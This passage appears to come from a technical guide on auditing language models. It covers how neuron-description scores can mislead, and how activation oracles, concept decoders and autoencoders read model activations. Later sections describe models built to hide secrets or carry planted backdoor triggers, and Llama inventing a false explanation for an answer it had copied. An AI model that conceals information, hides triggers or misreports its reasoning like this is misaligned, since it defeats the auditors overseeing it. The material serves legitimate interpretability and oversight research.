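| Simulated from "Canadian places" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

For "Canadian cities", the real and simulated activations both average 2. The products of their deviations from this average add up to 60, and the squared deviations add up to 48 and 80, so the correlation is

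$$r = \frac{60}{\sqrt{48 \times 80}} \approx 0.97$$

"Canadian places" covers both active tokens but scores only 0.79, because the description doesn't indicate that the neuron activates much more weakly on Ontario than on Ottawa. Correlation depends mostly on the strongest activations, so a description that leaves out the weak ones loses little and may even score higher. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so a simulator that predicted 1 for Ottawa instead of 10 would still score 0.97.

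The simulator's abilities also affect the score. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, object that simulation adds a second opaque model, so a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns rather than a good description. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher simulation scores on average than Llama 70B for the same descriptions.

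### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues, mainly at EleutherAI, used yes-or-no questions instead of predicting exact values. An SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, so the main thing to predict is whether it is active at all.

In detection, a scorer model judges whether whole passages match the description, five passages at a time. In one worked example, the description is about American football positions, specifically the tight end. The scorer should answer yes for a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and no for a list of month names from *The Lord of the Rings*.

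In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. "Tight end" would be a correct marking, while "about" and "men" in a sentence on coaches would be wrong. Unlike detection, which tests whether the description identifies the right kind of passage, fuzzing tests whether it identifies the right tokens.

Both are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate these costs for 100,000 features with 100 passages each:

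| Test | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The faster form of simulation needs the probabilities that the simulator assigns to the tokens in its prompt, but providers of the best closed models do not release these probabilities. An even cheaper test uses a small model to turn the description and the passages into vectors, then compares the vectors. It costs about $50 per 100,000 features.

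The researchers also asked people to rate 81 descriptions against 700 passages. Fuzzing scores agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). The vector comparison reached only 0.32, which may be enough to throw out very bad descriptions. However, the raters' four options ranged from unrelated to the text to describing the active tokens, and none covered descriptions that are too broad. These correlations therefore provide little evidence of how well any of the tests catches that fault.

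Features on which the tests disagree are worth reading by hand. One feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B had the description "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised the right verbs when they were marked, but nearly every English passage contains such a verb, so the description didn't help it pick out the passages on which the feature was active. Another description, of web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. It gave the right kind of text but not the part of the address on which the feature was active.

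Even on these easier tests, a typical description falls well short of a perfect score. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, the median description of a Gemma feature scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. A description taken from another feature scores 0.51. Descriptions written by a person did no better (0.75 and 0.74). The scorer causes some of the errors. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama replaced the 70-billion-parameter one as scorer, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.69, so scores are only comparable if they come from the same scorer.

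### How a poor description gets a good score

Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 of a million tokens. Its description matches 5,000 tokens, and the neuron is active on 800 of those. The description's recall is 80%, because it matches 800 of the 1,000 tokens on which the neuron is active. Its precision is only 16%, because the neuron is active on 800 of the 5,000 tokens it matches. An auditor who assumed the neuron was active on every matching token would be wrong about five times out of six.

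A balanced test would barely reveal the description's false matches. Suppose the test uses 100 active and 100 inactive tokens, chosen at random. The description gets about 80 of the active tokens right. It wrongly matches 4,200 of the 999,000 inactive tokens in the corpus, or 0.4%, so it also gets nearly all of the 100 inactive tokens right. Its accuracy is about 90%, and about two times in three the sample would contain no false matches.

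Using correlation instead of accuracy does not solve the problem. If the neuron and the description are each treated as on or off for every token, their correlation is 0.81 on the balanced sample, which passes OpenAI's threshold of 0.8, but 0.36 on the full million tokens, which is far below it.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show that OpenAI's scores had this weakness. OpenAI computed each score on ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its description is "year 2000 and 2001". The description fails the test only if one of the five random passages happens to contain "2001". If a share $p$ of the corpus does, the probability of this is

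$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one in a thousand passages were like this, the mistake would go unnoticed 99.5% of the time, even though half of what the description covers is wrong.

Huang and colleagues treated a description as correct if the neuron's activation was above zero on exactly the strings that the description covered. To find text that fit the description but didn't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each one in a sentence. To find text that activated the neuron but didn't fit the description, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered it. They checked the sentences by hand and judged over 95% valid.

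They ran this test on 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. By their count, about 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 0.6%, have descriptions that score this high. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. The mean F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. So these descriptions contain real information, but on average more than a third of the phrases that fit them don't activate the neuron.

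Some descriptions did not match when the neuron was active. One neuron was described as responding to 'the word "most" and words related to comparison', but it was active on "most people" and not on "the most talented artist", which is the actual comparison. Another was described as responding to days of the week, but it was active on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

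The recall figure is a slightly unfair test of OpenAI's claim, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak. OpenAI had said only that a score above 0.8 means the description accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activations. The low precision is harder to excuse, since a neuron described as activating on days of the week should activate on "Thursday".

A higher score within this top group did not mean a better description either. The correlation between OpenAI's score and F1 was -0.1. A strong correlation was unlikely because all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, but an auditor still can't use the score to choose among the best descriptions.

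### Harder negatives and clearer wording

Non-activating passages test a description more strictly when they are harder to tell apart from the activating ones. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that using random passages weakens their own tests. If a feature is active on "bank" only in sentences about rivers, random passages will rarely contain "bank", so the description "the word bank" would pass despite being too broad. They suggest instead using passages that activate other features with directions close to that of the feature under test. They also cite work showing that many existing descriptions cannot distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

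*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* uses an agent that revises its descriptions against counterexamples. This produces better descriptions than writing them in one attempt, and it leaves a record of the agent's tests. The auditor should still test the final description on passages the agent hasn't seen, because the agent has fitted its description to the others.

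Testing a description on harder passages does not help if it is unclear what the description covers. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", might or might not include question marks. The precision of such a description depends on who reads it. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their test, so their figures may overstate how well vague descriptions perform.

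One suggestion is to describe neurons in a formal language instead of ordinary English. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) does something close to this by having the explainer model write in a structured language. The resulting descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent, and in user studies they helped people form an accurate idea of what a feature responds to. Their fixed structure also let the researchers measure how complex features are at different layers. For an audit, the main benefit is that two people are more likely to agree on whether a description has failed, although the description is no more likely to be right.

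### Strong examples from a single dataset

The passages that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead even a careful reader. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an older language model from Google, and looked at a neuron's ten strongest sentences from each dataset.

Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs, so almost anyone looking at them would describe it as a neuron for song titles. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, the top ones began with dates. In sentences from novels, the top ones were about people taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

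To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set came from a neuron or was random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in only 14% of the random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets that came from random directions in activation space, which nobody has reason to think BERT uses. A clear pattern among the strongest examples is therefore poor evidence that a unit stands for one concept.

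Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons, besides annotators' mistakes, why the same direction in BERT's activations can seem to mean different things in different datasets. First, each dataset covers only a small part of the language, and BERT's activations differ so much between datasets that a simple classifier can tell which one a sentence came from. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and usually have something in common. A different dataset has different sentences at its far end, and they may have something else in common.

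Earlier researchers advised testing every description on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) addresses the risk that a description fits only one dataset, for neurons that predict one particular next token. It uses The Pile, a large collection of smaller datasets, and the passages that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two of them. A pattern that holds across different sources is more convincing. The paper acknowledges that a description could still be misleading if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text, and it does not study weaker activations.

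The illusion is probably less severe for SAE features. The BERT neurons had some value for every sentence, so annotators always had ten top sentences to interpret, whereas an SAE feature unrelated to a dataset is inactive on it. Prediction tests also catch some of what the annotators missed. When Paulo and colleagues scored descriptions of features from an SAE with random weights, the median fuzzing score was 0.55, barely above chance.

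Sampling passages across activation levels is another partial answer. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature for which an explainer was first given the passages that activated it most strongly. The explainer described the feature as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. When it was given passages from the whole range of activation, it added zones, cushions and the television character Buffy to the description, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

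Showing the explainer passages from the whole activation range doesn't always help. For another feature, the explainer used the strongest passages to write a description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. With passages from the whole range, it wrote a vague one about prepositions, articles and words of possession, which scored 0.54, close to guessing. Sampling from the whole range still gave better scores on average across 500 features. An auditor could generate a description each way and keep the better one. Either way, the test passages should come from the whole range, because the buffer description would have looked fine if it had been tested only on strong activations.

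### Whether the model uses what the neuron represents

A description can predict a neuron's activations perfectly and still mislead an auditor about the model, because the rest of the network may not use that neuron for anything related to the description. To check whether it does, the auditor has to change the activation and see what effect this has on the model's behaviour.

Huang and colleagues tested neuron descriptions by copying activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, replacing its activation with its activation from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They made similar tasks for other concepts, such as unit conversion for numbers, changes of tense for verbs, and capital cities for locations. These concepts cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's descriptions.

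They found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer in this way. They then changed many neurons in a layer at once, choosing them by the scores of their descriptions. On most tasks this worked no better than choosing neurons at random, so the descriptions would have been little help in deciding which parts of the model to edit. Descriptions about numbers were the exception.

Part of the problem is that concepts are spread over many neurons, which no description of a single neuron could fix. But Huang and colleagues also tried choosing neurons whose activations were high on the relevant tokens and low on the others, and this worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. This method had the advantage of using activations on the test inputs, but it still shows that useful groups of neurons existed and that OpenAI's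 descriptions did not identify them.

Intervention scoring, also from Paulo and colleagues, tests descriptions of what a feature does to the model's output. The target model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with extra activation of the feature. A scorer then estimates how likely the description $z$ is, given each continuation:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the feature increased})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

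If the description is "fruits and vegetables" and the altered continuation is about oranges, $S$ is positive. A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe, so the researchers compare only interventions that shift the model's output probabilities by the same amount.

One Gemma feature makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. More generally, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores. An auditor who threw out every feature with a low detection or fuzzing score would lose some that clearly affect what the model writes. But a high intervention score is no evidence that the auditor knows when the feature will be active.

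Later work also finds a gap between what a feature responds to and what it does. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". An SAE produced features that were each active mainly for one name. Removing one of them reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.7. With fifteen removed at once, the model was still right on 98% of the prompts. Features that distinguished more sharply between names tended to have weaker effects (correlation -0.56). When the prompts changed, the features' effects could become much weaker even if their activity stayed the same.

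This study covers one small model and one task, so the exact figures may not hold for other models or tasks. Still, it gives a case where a description such as "the name Mary" would score very well, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model depends on the feature. Feldhus and Kopf report a growing demand for causal tests in the field, although prediction from the description remains the most common automated method in the work they survey.

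### Testing on units with known answers

Every score so far measures agreement with activations or effects, because nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron. Researchers can instead build artificial units whose correct descriptions they know. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions made for this purpose. Most are operations on numbers or strings, but some imitate parts of a language model.

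To make an artificial neuron, they instructed Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, to answer 1 if a word is associated with some topic and 0 if it is not. The neuron's activation is the probability of a 1 relative to both answers:

$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

A neuron for plants and botany should have a high activation on "garden" and a low one on "car". The researchers checked this with words people had chosen for each of 140 topics. The average activation was 0.85 on words for the right topic and 0.08 on words for other topics. Another 60 neurons imitate neurons with no single meaning. Each responds to either of two unrelated topics, such as "winter sports" or "time and duration".

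Other functions have a planted exception. One returns the capital of any country, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. An explainer that only tries Japan and Mexico will describe it as a function from countries to capitals. The exception matters most in an audit, because a harmful behaviour may appear only in a few unusual cases.

The best assistant in the study, an agent that chose its own inputs and revised its hypotheses, did better than the methods that only read a fixed set of examples, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The descriptions tended to capture the general behaviour and miss local details. The result is from 2023, and agents in 2026 would presumably do much better, but the benchmark still tests for a kind of mistake that ordinary scores don't detect.

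For the verbal descriptions, a language model had to pick which of three input-output pairs fitted. The two wrong pairs came at random from other functions of the same type, so they would often be easy to rule out, like the random passages in detection.

Artificial units may also be easier to describe than real ones. Each FIND neuron has a short correct answer drawn from a list of familiar topics. An explainer that tends to guess broad topics would do well on FIND but badly on a real neuron that responds to a spelling or has no short description. FIND is harder in one respect, because the agent has to find activating inputs itself, while an auditor normally starts from stored passages that activate the neuron. An assistant that misses planted exceptions should not be trusted to find real ones, but an assistant that does well on FIND still has to be tested on the target model.

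### Before accepting a description

An auditor who only wants a suggestion of where to look can make do with a cheap detection or fuzzing score. If the description will appear in the audit as a finding, the following checks are worth the extra work:

1. Test on passages that the explainer did not see, from more than one dataset, including text like that which the target model handles in use.
2. Include weak activations as well as strong ones.
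3. Include near misses: the same words in other contexts, and passages that activate similar features.
4. Have a model write 20 phrases that fit the description, and count how many activate the neuron. Report this separately from the share of the neuron's activations that the description covers.
5. Compare the score with that of a description taken from another neuron, using the same scorer, and read the cases where detection and fuzzing disagree.
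6. Give the description to two people and see whether they agree on which passages it covers. If they don't, rewrite it and test again.
7. If the audit says that the model uses the neuron or feature for something, change its activation and check that the model's behaviour changes as the description implies, on more than one kind of prompt.

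## Training a model to answer questions about activations

A description covers what a neuron or feature responds to across many texts, but an auditor reading a transcript usually has a question about one moment in it. Suppose a user asks for help with fractions and the target model replies in very short words. The auditor wants to know whether the model took the user for a child, but can't tell from the transcript. The auditor could read the descriptions of every feature that was active on the user's message, or give the activations to an assistant model trained to answer questions about them, ask "Does the model think the user is a child?" and get a one-sentence answer.

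Training such an assistant requires examples with correct answers, and nobody knows the correct answer for an ordinary activation.

### Hidden instructions as an answer key

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, got round this by putting the answer into the target model themselves. They gave it an instruction, then trained a second model, the decoder, on questions that the instruction answers. One training example might go like this:

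1. The target model receives the instruction "Talk like a pirate", followed by the user message "How long should I boil an egg?"
2. A language model that can see the instruction writes a question, "How will the assistant speak?", and the answer, "Like a pirate".
3. The researchers save the target's activations at layer 15 for the eight tokens of the user message. They withhold the instruction's own activations.
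4. They insert the saved activations at layer 0 of the decoder, in place of its own activations for eight placeholder tokens. The question follows as ordinary text.
5. Training adjusts the decoder to make "Like a pirate" more probable. The target model does not change.

If $A$ is the set of saved activations, $q$ the question and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the tokens of the answer, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_{\text{decoder}}(y_t \mid A, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

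The decoder must not receive the instruction's activations, because it could recover the words "like a pirate" from them. The egg question doesn't mention pirates, so the decoder has to rely on whatever trace the instruction left in the activations of later tokens.

The abstract of *LatentQA* calls this data "pseudo-labeled". Each label states what the instruction said, so it is correct for the activations only if the target model took up the instruction and the activations at those eight tokens still encode it. If either condition fails, training rewards the decoder for an answer it could not have read from the activations, which teaches it to guess.

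### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) wanted a decoder that could answer any question, including kinds it had never trained on. They kept the hidden-instruction questions and added two other tasks. In one, the decoder answers yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as "Is this statement true?" In the other, it receives the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. The prediction task needs no labels, because the text itself contains the answer. It makes up roughly 600,000 of the million training examples.

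They also changed how the activations enter the model. At each placeholder token, the oracle's own activation $h$ after the second layer becomes

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $v$ is the vector from the target model. The scaling gives every inserted vector the same length as the activation already there, so the oracle can also accept an SAE feature's direction or the difference between two models' activations. Training took 10 GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

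The main tests used models with a planted behaviour of concealing information. In the Taboo test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each give hints about one word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the ordinary Gemma. Given activations from a prompt that did not contain the word, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used model internals. In another test, a Llama model follows an encoded instruction that it will not reveal, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. In a third, the model has information about the user's gender but denies having it. The oracle did at least as well as the best earlier internals method on all three tests, but a method using only text beat it on one. The best text method has the model continue a user message that begins with words like "The secret is".

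Models trained to give risky financial, medical or sporting advice were harder to audit. The oracle received the difference between the altered and original models' activations on an innocuous prompt, and an auditing agent used the oracle's answers to guess what the training had changed. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, about the same as with a specialised method that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject, such as risky finance. A higher score requires noticing that something is wrong with the model, which may not have been possible because these models behaved almost normally outside their subject.

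Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on invented biographies, gave them only a person's name, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food and other details. Accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to 14% with all three tasks, and to 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly. An auditor would therefore learn far more about this kind of knowledge by asking the target, unless it was hiding something.

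For the secret-keeping tests, the researchers wrote two versions of each question and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation prompts. An auditor of a real model can't choose the wording this way, because they have no known secret to check the answers against.

### What happens on unaltered models

A narrowly fine-tuned model's activations may be unusually easy to interpret, because narrow fine-tuning can shift them in one consistent direction. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda therefore tested the released oracles mainly on ordinary runs of Qwen 3 in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026). They asked questions such as "Is the model uncertain about something?" at points in its written reasoning. Of the answers to 77 such questions, 49% were too generic to be informative, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". Some specific answers were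 clearly made up. In a puzzle about ice cubes melting in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

Correct answers can also mislead. Much of the oracle's training consists of recovering nearby text, so it may report that a model is "uncertain about modular arithmetic" because the words "modular arithmetic" appear just before the token in question. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. An auditor learns nothing new from such an answer, because the words are already in the transcript.

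The researchers' cleanest test for text inversion used pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. For example, one version of a swimming-pool problem gave the pool's length and width, while the other gave only its floor area. They collected 54 neutral phrases from the target's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle at each one whether the target was missing information.

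| What the target model was processing | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|
| Complete problem | 59% |
| Incomplete problem, in the model's own words | 78% |
| Incomplete problem, with the phrase copied from the complete one | 57% |

In the first two rows alone, a "yes" is weak evidence that a problem is incomplete. If half of an auditor's problems were incomplete, a "yes" would raise the probability that a given problem is incomplete from 50% to 57%. Even this increase seems to come from the wording, because the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases where the words were identical and only the problem differed. It never correctly identified the missing fact. The activations on the neutral phrases may not contain the information at all, in which case no method could read it there. One way to find out would be to train a simple classifier on the same activations.

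On arithmetic, the oracle had to predict the target's answer before the target wrote it. The oracle produced "the number 10" for problems whose answers were -8369, 909, 2408 and 138.

The oracles did better when they could choose from a list. When given four possible reasons why the model was about to change course in its reasoning, the oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same few words. There were 15 questions, so the difference is about three correct answers. The oracle also detected a slight artificial push towards pirate talk before the target's text changed visibly. This fits the suspicion that its successes on planted-behaviour models depend on a consistent shift in the activations.

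### Building better oracles

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) traced some of these faults to the training questions. Many of the hidden-instruction questions ask for details of a prompt that the activations may not retain, so an oracle does best by being vague or guessing. The researchers replaced these questions with ones about the target's own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cuts a piece of written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on it. For instance, the first part might end with "So the total is 84." and the second begin with "Wait, I counted Tuesday twice." A suitable question would be "What is the model about to reconsider?", which the second part answers.

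This change raised the score on Bauer and colleagues' own benchmark, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. Other changes raised it to 0.435: using activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, using text written by the target model instead of web pages, and inserting the activations more strongly. The stronger insertion made little difference to the overall score but raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. They describe the gains as marginal in capability and substantial in ease of use, and report that the oracles "still hallucinate frequently".

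They also argue that some of the poor results came from how people used the oracles. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On one test for sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user, accuracy was therefore 50%, the same as chance. But the oracle usually assigned a higher probability to "Yes" for sycophantic runs than for ordinary ones. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random sycophantic run scores higher than a random ordinary one, was 0.83. An auditor should therefore rank runs by the probability of "Yes" and ignore the yes-or-no answer.

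This probably does not explain the earlier failure on sycophancy. Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUROC of only 0.60, even with activations from the target's whole reply, and a tendency to say "No" would lower that figure only if they computed it from bare yes-or-no answers. Their target model was larger, and its reasoning never mentioned the user's preference. A simple classifier on the same activations reached 0.77, although they tested it on the data it was trained on.

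The quality of an oracle's answers also depends on which tokens' activations it is given. When Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to change course, the original oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues found that a single token could work better than the whole sequence for identifying the secret words in Taboo.

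An auditor can easily remove many wrong answers by asking the same question ten times, with some randomness, and keeping the answer only if at least eight agree. On the secret-word task, this raised the share of correct answers from 47% to 94%, but it kept only 19% of the cases. In 1,000 cases, the auditor would keep 194 answers, about 183 of them right, and would lose about 283 right answers. That works well for an auditor who wants suggestions. But checking for agreement only helps with random errors, so if an oracle answered "the number 10" to every problem, its wrong answers would all pass the check.

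### Predictive concept decoders

Even a correct oracle answer gives the auditor no way to see what it was based on. The researchers behind *Predictive Concept Decoders* tackled this by splitting the assistant in two. An encoder reduces the activations to a list of concepts, and a decoder answers the question from that list without seeing the activations. For the activation $a^{(i)}$ at token $i$, the encoder computes

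$$z^{(i)} = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}\, a^{(i)} + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

where TopK keeps the 16 largest of 32,768 entries and sets the rest to zero. A second matrix then converts $z^{(i)}$ into a vector that the decoder can take as input.

The encoder resembles an SAE, but it is trained to help the decoder predict text rather than to reconstruct the activation. The researchers split web passages into three 16-token pieces. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processes the first two pieces, the encoder converts its activations on the second into concepts, and the decoder uses those concepts to predict the third. After training on 72 million tokens this way, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what the target assumes about its user.

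These questions also start from a planted fact, such as "Known detail: user = woman", but their labels are better than those from a bare instruction. The dataset includes a conversation only if the target's answers to several questions are consistent with the planted fact, which is some evidence that the target picked up the fact. The researchers trained on 78 user attributes and tested on two others, gender and age. The concept decoder eventually matched a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations.

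An existing pipeline for describing neurons supplied a short description of every concept, so a person can read the list of active concepts behind an answer. In one test case, the hidden message says that the user has "male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the user asks about hormonal imbalances. Relevant active concepts include the names "Jeff" and "Luis". An auditor can see from these why the decoder might answer "male". The encoder does not receive the question, so a leading question can change the answer but not the list. If the decoder answers that the target is worried about lawsuits and no active concept relates to law, the auditor has good reason to reject the answer.

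The researchers tried this on 50 harmful requests that Llama refuses, usually citing the user's safety. They asked the decoder, "Is the assistant more concerned about the user or itself?" About half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included "legal or formal contexts".

This support is weaker than it appears. The question invites an answer about self-interest, and the full description of the concept begins with "tokens like '.'", so the concept may be active on much ordinary text. An auditor could check this by running 50 harmless requests through the encoder and counting how often the same concept appears. Even if the concept is much rarer there, that would not show why the model refused, because a request for bomb-making instructions would activate concepts about law whatever the reason for the refusal.

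The evidence is better in a second case, where Llama often outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90%. An intervention also supports this explanation, since earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error.

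Restricting the decoder to 16 concepts per token sometimes makes it less accurate. In one test, it had to recognise that a disguised prompt was about to make Llama produce dangerous instructions. When the disguise was a dream, the concept decoder recognised the danger in 50% of cases, while every other method stayed below 30%, but with another disguise, removing the restriction more than tripled its performance. The unrestricted version also did best at revealing that Llama had copied an answer from a "top-secret shortcut" in the prompt. When asked directly how it got the answer, Llama tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. An auditor may therefore get a better answer from the unrestricted version, but will have no list of concepts to check it against.

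The list itself is only as good as the concept descriptions. When the researchers inserted known concepts into the activations, an ordinary SAE produced more features that were directly relevant than their encoder did. An auditor who mainly wants to read the list may be better off with the SAE.

### Catching a wrong answer

Small changes in wording can decide whether an oracle finds something. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested an oracle on activations from 16 runs in which the target model had already written down its choice, so the task should have been easy. The oracle was right in two runs when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in seven when asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations. It did better still with a closed question that named the possible answers. A negative result isn't evidence that something is absent if the same wording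 fails on cases with a known answer, so the auditor should test each wording on such cases first.

The order of the options can also affect the oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks the oracle whether the target believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", asks again with the two words swapped, and averages the oracle's preference over both versions. Averaging cancels out a preference for whichever option comes last.

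An answer can also take its content from the question. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) sorts wrong answers about a secret word by where they came from. Some, such as "secret", repeat the question, while others, such as "password", repeat the prompt given to the target. An auditor can quickly check for this by searching the question and the prompt for the answer's key word. For yes-or-no answers, the auditor can expose the same fault by asking opposite questions. If an oracle answers yes to both "Is the model missing information?" and "Does the model have all the information it needs?", its answers provide no information about the model.

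The auditor should also ask the question with an unrelated activation, and with none. If the answer stays the same, it came from the question or from what the oracle had already learned. Jakkli and colleagues tested an oracle on Chinese models that give false answers on politically censored topics. The oracle, itself a fine-tuned Qwen, answered as well or better with no activations inserted, because it had already learned the censored facts. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study, recommends this test as standard.

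*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) includes a similar control for planted behaviours. The researchers grade the oracle's answers about one altered model against a different model's quirk, for example checking answers about a cake-baking model for military submarines. At an early layer, between 2.7% and 6.4% of these answers passed, almost all because of a single prompt about a dystopian future of intelligent machines. At a deeper layer, none passed. To count as a real finding, the pass rate for a model's own quirk has to be well above the rate in this control.

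It is harder to notice when an oracle misses something in the activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on the original model and applied them to altered copies, but an auditor may have only the altered model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles trained on top of a model that already hides a secret word, and finds that they can fail to report the word even when the activations contain it. One of its tests forces every target model to give the same neutral reply, so that the reply cannot reveal the word. To find such omissions, the auditor can compare the oracle with one trained on an earlier version of the model, or train a simple classifier to check whether the activations contain the concept.

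Even with these checks, somebody has to know or assume the training answers. One alternative is to train on questions about behaviour, which researchers can answer by running the target. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) does this with an "observer", a separate role within the target model that sees the whole conversation and answers questions about what the model did or will do. On held-out tests for sycophancy, cheating and lying, the observer had a mean AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.796 for an activation oracle, which did slightly worse than a model reading only the transcript. The observer shares the target's weights, so an auditor who suspects the target of deception has as much reason to be cautious about its answers as about a model's descriptions of its own features.

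*Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without labelled answers. The model receives a direction in activation space and writes a passage that should produce activations in the same direction. The auditor can run the passage through the target model and measure whether it does. The paper tests this method on small planted backdoors, each of which makes the target produce a fixed phrase after a trigger. Given the direction that detects the trigger, the trained model named the trigger in 69% of samples when it was a familiar word such as "Norway" or "violin", but never when it was a three-digit code.

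## Training a model to put activations into words without labelled answers

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model turns an activation into text and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards the first model when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. An NLA therefore largely avoids two requirements of an activation oracle, which needs labelled training answers and an auditor who thinks of the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

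### From an activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of the target model. One stays unchanged and supplies the activations. Another, the verbaliser, writes the text, and the reconstructor reads it. For a single activation, the steps are:

1. The target model processes a passage. The researchers save its activation $h$ at one token, from a middle or late layer, and scale it to length 1.
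2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks it to explain a vector, with the activation in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It writes an explanation $z$, usually four or five short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from, reads $z$ and produces an estimate $\hat{h}(z)$. It has no access to the passage or to $h$.
4. The researchers compute the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}(z)$.

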